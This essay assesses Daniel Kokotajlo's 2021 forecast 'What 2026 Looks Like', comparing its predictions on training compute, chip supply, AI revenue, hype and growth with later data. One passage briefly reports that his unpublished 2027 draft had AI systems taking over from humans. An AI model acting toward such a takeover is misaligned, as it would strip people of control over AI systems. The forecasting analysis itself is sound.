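# Compute spending, AI hype and US–China rivalry in Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

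## The 2021 post and how it has been graded

*What 2026 looks like* is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence, told year by year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo published it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about advanced AI discuss their work. Much of the story concerns what AI systems can do and how people use them to persuade one another. It also covers what companies pay to train a model, whether factories can make enough chips, whether the economy grows any faster, and how the United States and China fight over hardware.

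Kokotajlo had studied philosophy in graduate school and in 2021 worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI could bring. OpenAI hired him the following year. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a sequel to the story, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. When he wrote the 2021 post, the leading model was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT came out about sixteen months after the post.

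### A history written forwards

The post began as a contribution to a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete stories of one possible future, written in chronological order. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it was true and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most authors instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't follow a chosen ending. He also thought that serious discussion of AI had become too abstract, and that writing out a concrete case can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed.

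One of Kokotajlo's motives was economic. The post quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write down world output for every year until an "insane intelligence explosion". Shlegeris said he could not write even one such trajectory, except for a ridiculously fast one. Kokotajlo also found such a trajectory hard to write. He reports making "a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted, and he several times kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better.

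Readers need some vocabulary to understand his numbers. A training run is a single computation in which developers use data to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size; GPT-3 has 175 billion. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total FLOP in a training run. A fab is a computer chip factory. Export controls are government limits on selling chips or chipmaking equipment to another country.

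The table gives what Kokotajlo wrote for each year on these subjects. A dash means that he wrote nothing specific for that year.

| Year | Training runs | Chips | Hype and revenue | Growth | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Models about the size of GPT-3, trained on images and video as well as text | – | Hype is building; people pay for chatbots because they are fun; the chatbot market grows faster than the projected 30% a year | – | – |
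| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train | Training uses a significant fraction of the output of Nvidia and other chip companies | Hype is "insane"; revenue repays training costs within a year or so; venture capital pours into startups whose apps mostly do not work yet | – | – |
| 2024 | Nothing substantially bigger; the largest run uses about 5×10²⁵ FLOP; companies refine the models they have | The shortage starts to ease as new fabs open; AI helps to design chips, with a small effect | Hype begins to fade; growth in chatbot users slows; some of the failed apps start to work | Any effect on GDP is too small to detect | The US and China fight a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs; China privately brings forward its date for annexing Taiwan |
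| 2025 | Models have trillions of parameters, but the fashion is for running them longer; a run that cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million | Ordinary hardware progress and specialised AI chips make computation cheaper | – | – | – |
| 2026 | Bigger models, trained for longer | A new shortage; companies are building a "bewildering" number of fabs | AI assistants become lucrative; hype grows again; the stock market is "going crazy" | No acceleration of gross world product (the world economy's total yearly output) | Patchwork, poorly enforced rules on AI propaganda; gridlock in the US and other Western governments |

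### What kind of forecast it is

"What 2026 Looks Like" is hard to grade because it is a chain of best guesses, with each year building on the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that Kokotajlo had an even chance of getting each year broadly right, given that he had got the earlier years right. His chance of getting all five right would be only about 3%, even if the story was the most plausible one he knew of. He wrote that he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his account. A mistake about 2023 would also leave the 2024 chapter describing the aftermath of something that never happened.

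Kokotajlo did not attach probabilities to his claims either, so they cannot be scored with the usual methods, which compare a forecaster's confidence in each claim with whether it came true. Readers also cannot tell whether a dash in the table means that he expected nothing much to happen or that he did not address the subject.

Kokotajlo added the explicit statements on training compute and world output the day after publication, after the researcher Rohin Shah described the post as qualitative. They are still forecasts from August 2021. He told one commenter that the post was too imprecise to score. Five years later, in an interview with Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), he called his predictions about fabs "insufficiently quantitative" to judge how wrong they were, though he thinks they were too optimistic.

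Unlike the 2021 post, *AI 2027* is full of measurable predictions, included so that they could be checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on those measures was roughly 65% of the forecast pace. Calculating such a figure for the 2021 post would require first deciding what many of its sentences meant.

### The missing year

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." The published version stops in a world with excited investors and ordinary economic growth, so it looks much tamer than his full forecast.

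In a note added below the post after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI systems taking over from humans. When he wrote the post, his median date for advanced AI was around 2029, and he pictured runaway technological change between 2027 and 2029. He said he left 2027 out because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write and wanted to put the rest online first. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel more bluntly, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that he had "basically chickened out" and deleted the last chapter.

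He added the note because he suspected that readers who thought advanced AI was twenty or more years off had agreed with the story without seeing where it led. Without the note, a reader could take the table's flat growth in 2026 as a forecast that AI would be economically minor. In Kokotajlo's full version, growth is unremarkable until just before humans lose control, so nobody could see this coming from GDP. Comparing the published years with events can test the forecast of flat growth, but not what he expected to come afterward, which he cared about most.

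### The evaluation of February 2025

The most systematic attempt at grading is a 2025 LessWrong post, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. It lists every claim in the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could pass for a meaningful prediction, 35 in all. They range from precise claims, like the one about training compute, to vague ones like "the hype is building".

The evaluator scored each claim for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous, or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty ran from 1, for things already generally known when Kokotajlo wrote, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to extrapolate from. The scheme came from Arb, a research group that had used it to score the predictions of twentieth-century futurists. The evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick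 web search when feeling particularly unsure.

The counts by year are below. The last column is a calculation from those counts.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Mean correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row differs from the one in the evaluation, which lists 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong. Those two totals do not match the sums of the yearly counts. The overall total of 35 claims is correct, although a commenter who noticed the error concluded that there must be 37. The evaluation also gives a mean correctness of 1.43, which would require 50 points across 35 claims. The yearly counts give 47 points, for a mean of 1.34. The evaluator changed several marks after showing a draft to the forecaster Eli Lifland,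 so the average and the table may come from different versions.

None of this overturns the finding that a little over half the claims were right and a fifth were wrong. The decline in accuracy over time is at least as informative as these overall figures. Seven of nine claims for 2022 were right, compared with seven of sixteen for 2024. The evaluator expected a decline, which was reasonable because each year in the story builds on the last.

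There are several reasons to treat the score with caution. To assign the difficulty marks, somebody in 2025 had to judge what had looked hard in 2021, after four years in which much of it had become familiar. Every claim counts equally, whether it is about the largest computation in the world or the mood of the press. Lifland, the one outside reader whose comments changed the marks, was by then Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, and he did not check every claim or endorse every mark. The evaluator also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to mark the 2022 and 2023 claims. Its correctness marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale with a range of only two points. The model had no web search, so this is weak evidence that the human marks were wrong. It did pick up a forecast that the evaluator had misread and left out, that the chatbot market would beat its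 projected 30% growth, which was one of the few numerical economic claims in the story.

What Arb calls a smartness score is correctness multiplied by difficulty, with a maximum of 10. The evaluation gives Kokotajlo an average of 3.37 and cites an average of 2.50 for Isaac Asimov from Arb's earlier work. The evaluator concedes that the comparison is hardly fair. Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, and Kokotajlo at most three and a half.

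### How much credit Kokotajlo deserves

The most favorable assessment came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025 that Kokotajlo "got it all right." In the next paragraph, Alexander listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as the post had predicted. An AI first matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive, and most of the story's last two years had not yet happened.

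That list of exceptions is short compared with the evaluator's seven misses and nine partial hits, and Alexander was not a neutral judge. He had volunteered to help write *AI 2027*, and the article was meant to launch it. He also dated the 2021 post to two years before ChatGPT, which overstates Kokotajlo's lead by about eight months. When Alexander told Patel that the forecast was "almost exactly right", Kokotajlo objected that this was hyping it "a little bit too much". He said he had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong, and that the post had held up pretty well overall. The praise does not come only from collaborators. Collier, who had no part in either scenario, found the predictions "frighteningly accurate" while pressing Kokotajlo on fabs and propaganda.

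A LessWrong commenter who admired the post asked whether the story, though startling to outsiders in 2021, would have seemed a slightly boring default to the best-informed people in the field. Counting the post's correct predictions can't answer that. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point, recalling that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that the story seemed about right. He thought this took little away from the achievement, because good forecasting mostly consists of watching the right things before others do and then extrapolating in a fairly basic way.

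His recollection is four years old, but it gives him less credit, which is a reason to believe it. It also suggests that the forecasts should be strong on the technology, since people inside AI companies in 2021 knew a lot about training runs but had no special knowledge of factory construction or trade policy. This fits the evaluator's impression that claims about the technology held up better than claims about society at large.

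Kokotajlo said in advance that anyone who wanted to use the story's errors against his judgment should produce their own trajectory from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate, and he would "bow deeply in respect". This is partly fair, since a more detailed forecast has more ways to be wrong, and a critic who made no forecast in 2021 took no such risk. But the terms also suit him, because very few people wrote anything of the kind, and a forecaster who made five careful claims and got them all right would not qualify.

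The closest thing to a rival forecast is a dated list of predictions that Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Berkeley, left in the comments under the post. He predicted that Elon Musk would return to "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. Musk launched xAI in July of that year, according to a TIME profile of Hendrycks, who by then was advising the company on safety. Whether "safe" applies is debatable, but the prediction named a person and a year, which made it easier to prove wrong than anything in Kokotajlo's chapter for 2023. Another of Hendrycks's predictions, on financial viability, is harder to settle. Collier puts OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2023 at more than $2 billion a year, which is good evidence that customers would pay but doesn't show that the company covered its costs.

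Two items are too few to show which document predicted better, and the other document is a list of separate predictions rather than the connected story Kokotajlo asked for. Grading both on the same scale would be a better test. The evaluator invited such comparisons in 2025 but graded only Kokotajlo's predictions.

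## Training budgets and the supply of chips

An AI company decides the size of its training runs, within its means, but the supply of chips depends on factories that other companies began building years earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts about training runs include his most accurate number and several that missed, while his forecasts about factories were less accurate.

### Bigger models, then a pause

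The parameter counts in the story's 2024 and 2025 chapters are hard to reconcile. The largest models still have about half a trillion parameters in 2024, but in 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already". Reaching even two trillion would take a fourfold increase, and the story has no obvious year in which that happens.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he got the "trillions" by extrapolating recent growth in model size, with the work of Ajeya Cotra in mind. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train an AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. The pause seems to come instead from thinking about limits. A training run that already lasts a year and uses a significant share of Nvidia's output is hard to scale up tenfold.

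The commenter SoerenMind found the 2023 figure surprisingly low, since half a trillion parameters is only about three times the size of GPT-3, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't confident in the figure. He imagined companies training modestly bigger models on much more and better data, because they would care about the cost of running a model as well as training it.

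### The largest run of 2024

For each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust its parameters, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with half a trillion parameters, Kokotajlo's 2024 figure of 5×10²⁵ FLOP implies about 17 trillion tokens, more than fifty times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

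Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is within about 25% of Kokotajlo's figures for parameters, training compute and tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which implies 15.6 trillion tokens. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for this and other large runs.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of estimate |
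|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | Low precision |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | High precision |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6×10²⁶ | High precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5×10²⁶ | Not stated |

The exact match with Gemini 1.0 Ultra is partly luck. Google didn't publish the model's training compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from hardware details and test scores. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Still, Kokotajlo was forecasting a rise of about 160 times from GPT-3's roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, and he seems to have been right to within a factor of about two. The February 2025 evaluator counted this among his three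 most impressive predictions.

The claim that 2024 saw "nothing substantially bigger" holds for model releases but is weaker for training. About fourteen months passed between the releases of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. But Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so much of its training probably took place in 2024, and Collier objected in the interview that developers had trained some bigger models that year.

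The pause ended abruptly with Grok 4, which used ten times Kokotajlo's 2024 figure. In September 2026 it was still the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate, but developers now disclose so little that a larger run has probably gone unreported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Another year at that rate would take Grok 4's figure to 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Models in the story's 2026 chapter are also bigger and train for longer, but the chapter gives no compute figure to check.

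Kokotajlo was also right that in 2025 size alone stopped impressing people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Other companies had put much of their computing into experiments on better training methods. His prediction of "trillions of parameters" is harder to check because most leading developers no longer publish the count. The count has also become ambiguous. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, announced in 2025, had nearly two trillion parameters but used only 288 billion per token.

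### The falling price of a fixed result

The 2025 chapter depends on Kokotajlo's assumption that between 2020 and 2025 hardware would give ten times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of ten. Together these changes make training a hundred times cheaper, so a run that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million in 2025. Nobody ran one that expensive in 2020. Cotra guessed that the most expensive run so far had cost between $2 million and $8 million. Each tenfold improvement over five years is a factor of about 1.58 a year, so the two together cut the cost of training by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

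Kokotajlo based both factors on Cotra's report. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and the computation needed for a fixed result to halve every two to three years. Kokotajlo assumed both would fall about 50% faster. If both halving times start at 2.5 years, that speedup gives a factor of eight each and a price of about $16 million. His rounded factors of ten require halving every 1.5 years. He set willingness to spend, the most a developer will put into one run, slightly below Cotra's projection, which reached $1 billion in 2025.

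Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the assumptions in Cotra's report with what happened afterward. Its data come from Epoch AI via John Crox, who had used them to grade a later model of the same kind. The table below adds Kokotajlo's assumptions and shows how each set of rates affects the hypothetical $1 billion run.

| | Cotra (2020) | Kokotajlo (2021) | Epoch AI's data |
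|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, yearly factor | 1.3 | 1.58 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress, yearly factor | 1.3–1.4 | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| Combined gain over five years | 13–23 times | 100 times | About 1,300 times |
| Price in 2025 of a $1 billion run of 2020 | $44–79 million | $10 million | Under $1 million |

Kokotajlo was too optimistic about hardware and far too pessimistic about algorithms. Over five years, the observed rates give about 5 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms that are 243 times better, whereas his figure for each was 10. His hardware estimate would have been more accurate if he had kept Cotra's number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. It has grown faster since 2023, by a factor of 1.49 a year, but even that rate gives only about a sevenfold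 increase in five years.

The figure for algorithms is much less certain because researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They have to infer it by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI's central estimate is a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 6. At the bottom of that range, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the $1 billion run would cost about $7 million in 2025, not far from Kokotajlo's answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes another Epoch AI estimate, that the required computation halves about every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of around 180 in five years.

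Cotra had warned that this was the weakest part of the report. Its main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for an AI that transforms the economy. Kokotajlo's adjustment shortened the halving time to 18 months, almost reversing Cotra's change. The adjustment was still too small, because the original measurement was a poor guide. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task.

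### Why nobody trains for a year

Fast algorithmic progress also helps explain why the year-long training run never arrived. Suppose a developer wants a model finished by a certain date and must choose its chips and methods when training starts. Starting earlier allows more computing time but means using worse technology. If technology improves by a factor of g a year, the effective compute of a run lasting T years is proportional to T ÷ gᵀ, which is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, g is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing.

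With Kokotajlo's factor of 2.5 a year, the same formula gives 13 months, so the year-long training run in his scenario was sensible on his assumptions. It became a bad idea because algorithms improved much faster than he expected.

Actual runs were well short of either limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027. That trend implies that a frontier run in 2023 took two to three months.

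### Final runs, research and data centres

Kokotajlo probably also overestimated the cost of a 2023 training run, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the cost of the most expensive run to date using Epoch AI's estimates, which count the energy and the wear on the hardware during the run. The record had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, after growing roughly tenfold since GPT-4, so GPT-4 must have cost tens of millions by this measure. Collier credits Kokotajlo with a hit on training costs, using a figure of more than $100 million, and an accounting that includes more of the surrounding work could support that figure.

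Estimates of training budgets depend heavily on how much of the surrounding work they include. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's and 12% of Z.ai's.

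In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about 10. Kokotajlo's story gives prices only for single runs, so it doesn't forecast a laboratory's total spending on compute.

Those bills have grown much faster than the price of a training run would suggest. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Much of this spending pays for answering users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and running its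 products, whereas research took the larger share in 2024.

Beyond the laboratories' bills, money also goes into buildings and machines. One campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, represents about $35 billion of capital. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. The story includes plenty of investment but gives no total for data centres. A reader who judged the industry's scale from its figure of hundreds of millions per training run would have been wrong by orders of magnitude.

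This spending is also relevant to the claim that training would take up a significant fraction of Nvidia's output. At the end of 2025, all of OpenAI's work, for research and for customers, used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Its share was smaller a year earlier, and a single training run used only a fraction of that share.

### Relief that never came

In August 2021, when Kokotajlo was writing, carmakers had lots full of unfinished vehicles that lacked chips costing a few dollars. In his story, the chip shortage eases in 2024, even though demand is as strong as ever, because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs".

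Makers of ordinary chips responded to the pandemic shortage by expanding too much. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, customers had double-booked their orders, which left manufacturers with idle capacity and heavy losses. The experience made the industry reluctant to expand again. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as ChatGPT set off a rush for AI hardware.

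AI chips remained scarce in 2024. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300 sold out almost immediately in every production cycle that year, according to industry research cited in Supply Chain Connect's *Navigating a Deepening AI Chip Crunch* (2025). The February 2025 evaluator found seven fabs that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Three looked capable of making chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The count came from Wikipedia and may be incomplete, but seven is far fewer than "lots". Collier noted that companies had planned many new fabs but nearly all were late, which fits Kokotajlo's own view that he was too optimistic.

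Kokotajlo could have caught this in 2021, because a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so one producing in 2024 had to be under way by about 2022. The best argument for the forecast is that chips were not always the tightest limit, since CNAS names electricity for data centres as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. But companies without the power to run more chips were still short of computing, and new fabs had nothing to do with that constraint.

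Kokotajlo had a second reason to expect hardware to keep improving. In his scenario for 2024, AI helps to design chips, which saves skilled labour and time and so makes it easier for new companies to enter the business. He called the effect small but growing, and in the interview he accepted that he had overestimated it. Even a larger effect would have done little for supply, because the industry was short of manufacturing capacity rather than designers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips and rely on TSMC to make them, so a new competitor with a cheap, AI-assisted design would have to wait for the same manufacturer.

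### The shortage of 2026

The new shortage in the story arrived on time, but it was an existing shortage that got worse. An AI chip needs a logic die to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and advanced packaging to join the two. Packaging was in the shortest supply in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic. They could still get more logic by outbidding smartphone makers, but there was no comparable supply of memory or packaging left to buy.

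By 2026 logic chips were running short too. Use of TSMC's busiest advanced production lines rose from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year, and its chief executive estimated demand at about three times what the company could make. Memory makers faced an additional problem because each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, said the shortage could last until 2030. The packaging shortage had eased, but analysts still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of it.

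The supply of chips still grew, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year. Demand has grown faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to produce AI-generated text was growing three to four times a year and demand for it about ten times. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years before, although old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear. This runs against Kokotajlo's expectation that computation would keep getting cheaper.

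Kokotajlo also wrote that companies in 2026 would be building a "bewildering" number of fabs. TSMC has one working fab in Arizona and plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. It is also building in Japan and Germany. Customers had booked all the output of its fourth Arizona fab before construction began. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

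## Revenue, hype and economic growth

Developers can keep bidding for scarce chips only while customers or investors supply the money, and Kokotajlo expected customers to start paying early.

### Paying back a training run

In the story's 2023 chapter, revenue is high enough to repay the cost of training "within a year or so". Kokotajlo based this on an estimate by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year. That was about 20 times the model's training cost, so GPT-3 would have paid for itself in under three weeks. Kokotajlo allowed for a much slower payback because he expected the next models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

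Gwern's figure was probably far too high. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had expected just under $30 million in total revenue for 2022. That revenue would have had to grow about tenfold to repay even a $300 million training run within a year.

After ChatGPT, revenue grew much faster than that. Collier cites a rate of $2 billion a year for OpenAI at the end of 2023, about 20 times the higher estimate of GPT-4's training cost, which was roughly $100 million. By coincidence, Gwern had estimated the same 20-to-1 ratio for GPT-3.

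This comparison makes OpenAI's finances look better than they were, for two reasons. The $2 billion is an annual rate as of year-end, and the company was earning less when it released GPT-4 in March. It also had to pay for the computers that answered users' questions. According to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after such costs, was 33% in early 2025. If the margin was similar in 2023, $2 billion of revenue left about $670 million. That would cover a $100 million training run in two months. A $500 million run, which is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind, would take nine months.

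The forecast therefore holds at both the prices Kokotajlo assumed and the actual prices. The February 2025 evaluation ranked it among his three most impressive forecasts, and it deserves a high mark, though he based it partly on an inaccurate number.

### Paying for everything else

The answer changes once we count the costs of research, staff and serving users. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI companies, in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's come from its filing with the US securities regulator, as described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted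 figures exclude employees' stock pay and, for Anthropic, a charge for matching staff donations to charity.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |

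OpenAI's accounts for the first quarter show revenue of $5.7 billion and service delivery costs of $3.5 billion. The remaining $2.2 billion covered only about a quarter of the $8.6 billion spent on research and development. OpenAI also spent more than it earned in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts revenue at $13.07 billion, and Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts spending at $34 billion.

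A company can lose money like this even if every model it trains pays for itself. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the next year, after the cost of serving users. If the company spends $3 billion that year on training a successor, it loses $1 billion overall. If its earnings and training spending then both triple, it loses $3 billion. This is the most favorable interpretation of OpenAI's losses, since it ignores the experiments and unreleased models that take up most research spending.

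Anthropic comes much closer to covering all its costs. It lost $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on computing bought at high short-term prices. Over the nine months, it spent about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue. This is a stronger result than Kokotajlo's 2023 sentence required, because that sentence concerned only training costs.

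Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported revenues are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's method raises its reported revenue but shouldn't change its profit or loss, because it records the partners' share as a cost.

Both companies have also committed to buying computing for years ahead. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examines $630 billion of that and finds that Anthropic must pay 70% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI had promised cloud companies about $665 billion through 2030. Whether AI companies can cover their costs therefore depends heavily on revenue they have not yet earned, which Kokotajlo's one-year payback does not take into account.

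### Did hype fade in 2024?

In the story, AI hype peaks in 2023 and recovers in 2026. It fades in between because the expectations of 2022 and 2023 have not come true and most people who enjoy chatbots already use them.

In the comments in 2021, Kokotajlo explained that hype depends on both what a technology can do and how many people have come across it. Hype can therefore jump when a product reaches the public, even if the underlying system has barely improved. It then overshoots, and disappointment follows.

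ChatGPT is a good example of the first half. Developers had access to closely related models for months before its release in November 2022. OpenAI's main change was to offer one through a free, simple chat page, and public interest surged.

The second half is more contentious. The February 2025 evaluation lists the predicted fading of hype in 2024 among the story's clearest misses, but a commenter replied that the prediction seemed "completely on the money". Both views are defensible because different measures of hype moved in different directions that year.

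OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. Percentage growth was slower than in ChatGPT's first year, which was inevitable for a product that started from zero, but the market was not "mostly captured" if it could triple in 13 months. OpenAI's revenue also kept rising, to $3.7 billion for 2024.

Investment rose too. AI companies raised more than $100 billion in 2024, over 80% more than in 2023, according to Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding. Nvidia's share price rose by about 170% in 2024, after rising by about 240% in 2023. Investors' enthusiasm was still growing, though a little more slowly.

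The press and professional commentators were more doubtful. In June 2024 Goldman Sachs published a report titled *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*. In August the research firm Gartner said that generative AI had passed the "peak of inflated expectations", its term for the top of a hype cycle. In November several news outlets reported that bigger models were bringing smaller improvements than developers had hoped.

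The commenter's view is reasonable if "hype" means the mood of commentators. The evaluation is still right about the forecast as written, because Kokotajlo expected hype to fade for a specific reason that proved wrong. He thought the chatbot audience would have little room left to grow, but people kept signing up while commentators complained. His general mechanism was more accurate than this application of it, since expectations did overshoot in 2023.

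### The stock market in 2026

In the story, AI assistants are making serious money by 2026 and the stock market is "going crazy". The revenue prediction is easy to confirm. According to Tully, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Ordinary users were paying too, and 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December.

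Kokotajlo named no index or price level for the stock market, so his prediction is hard to disprove, but 2026 fits it about as well as any year could. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in its June share offering, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion. *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (Associated Press, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading and that its shares closed up 17%. At the closing price, investors valued Anthropic at roughly 26 times its annual revenue, as estimated from the third quarter.

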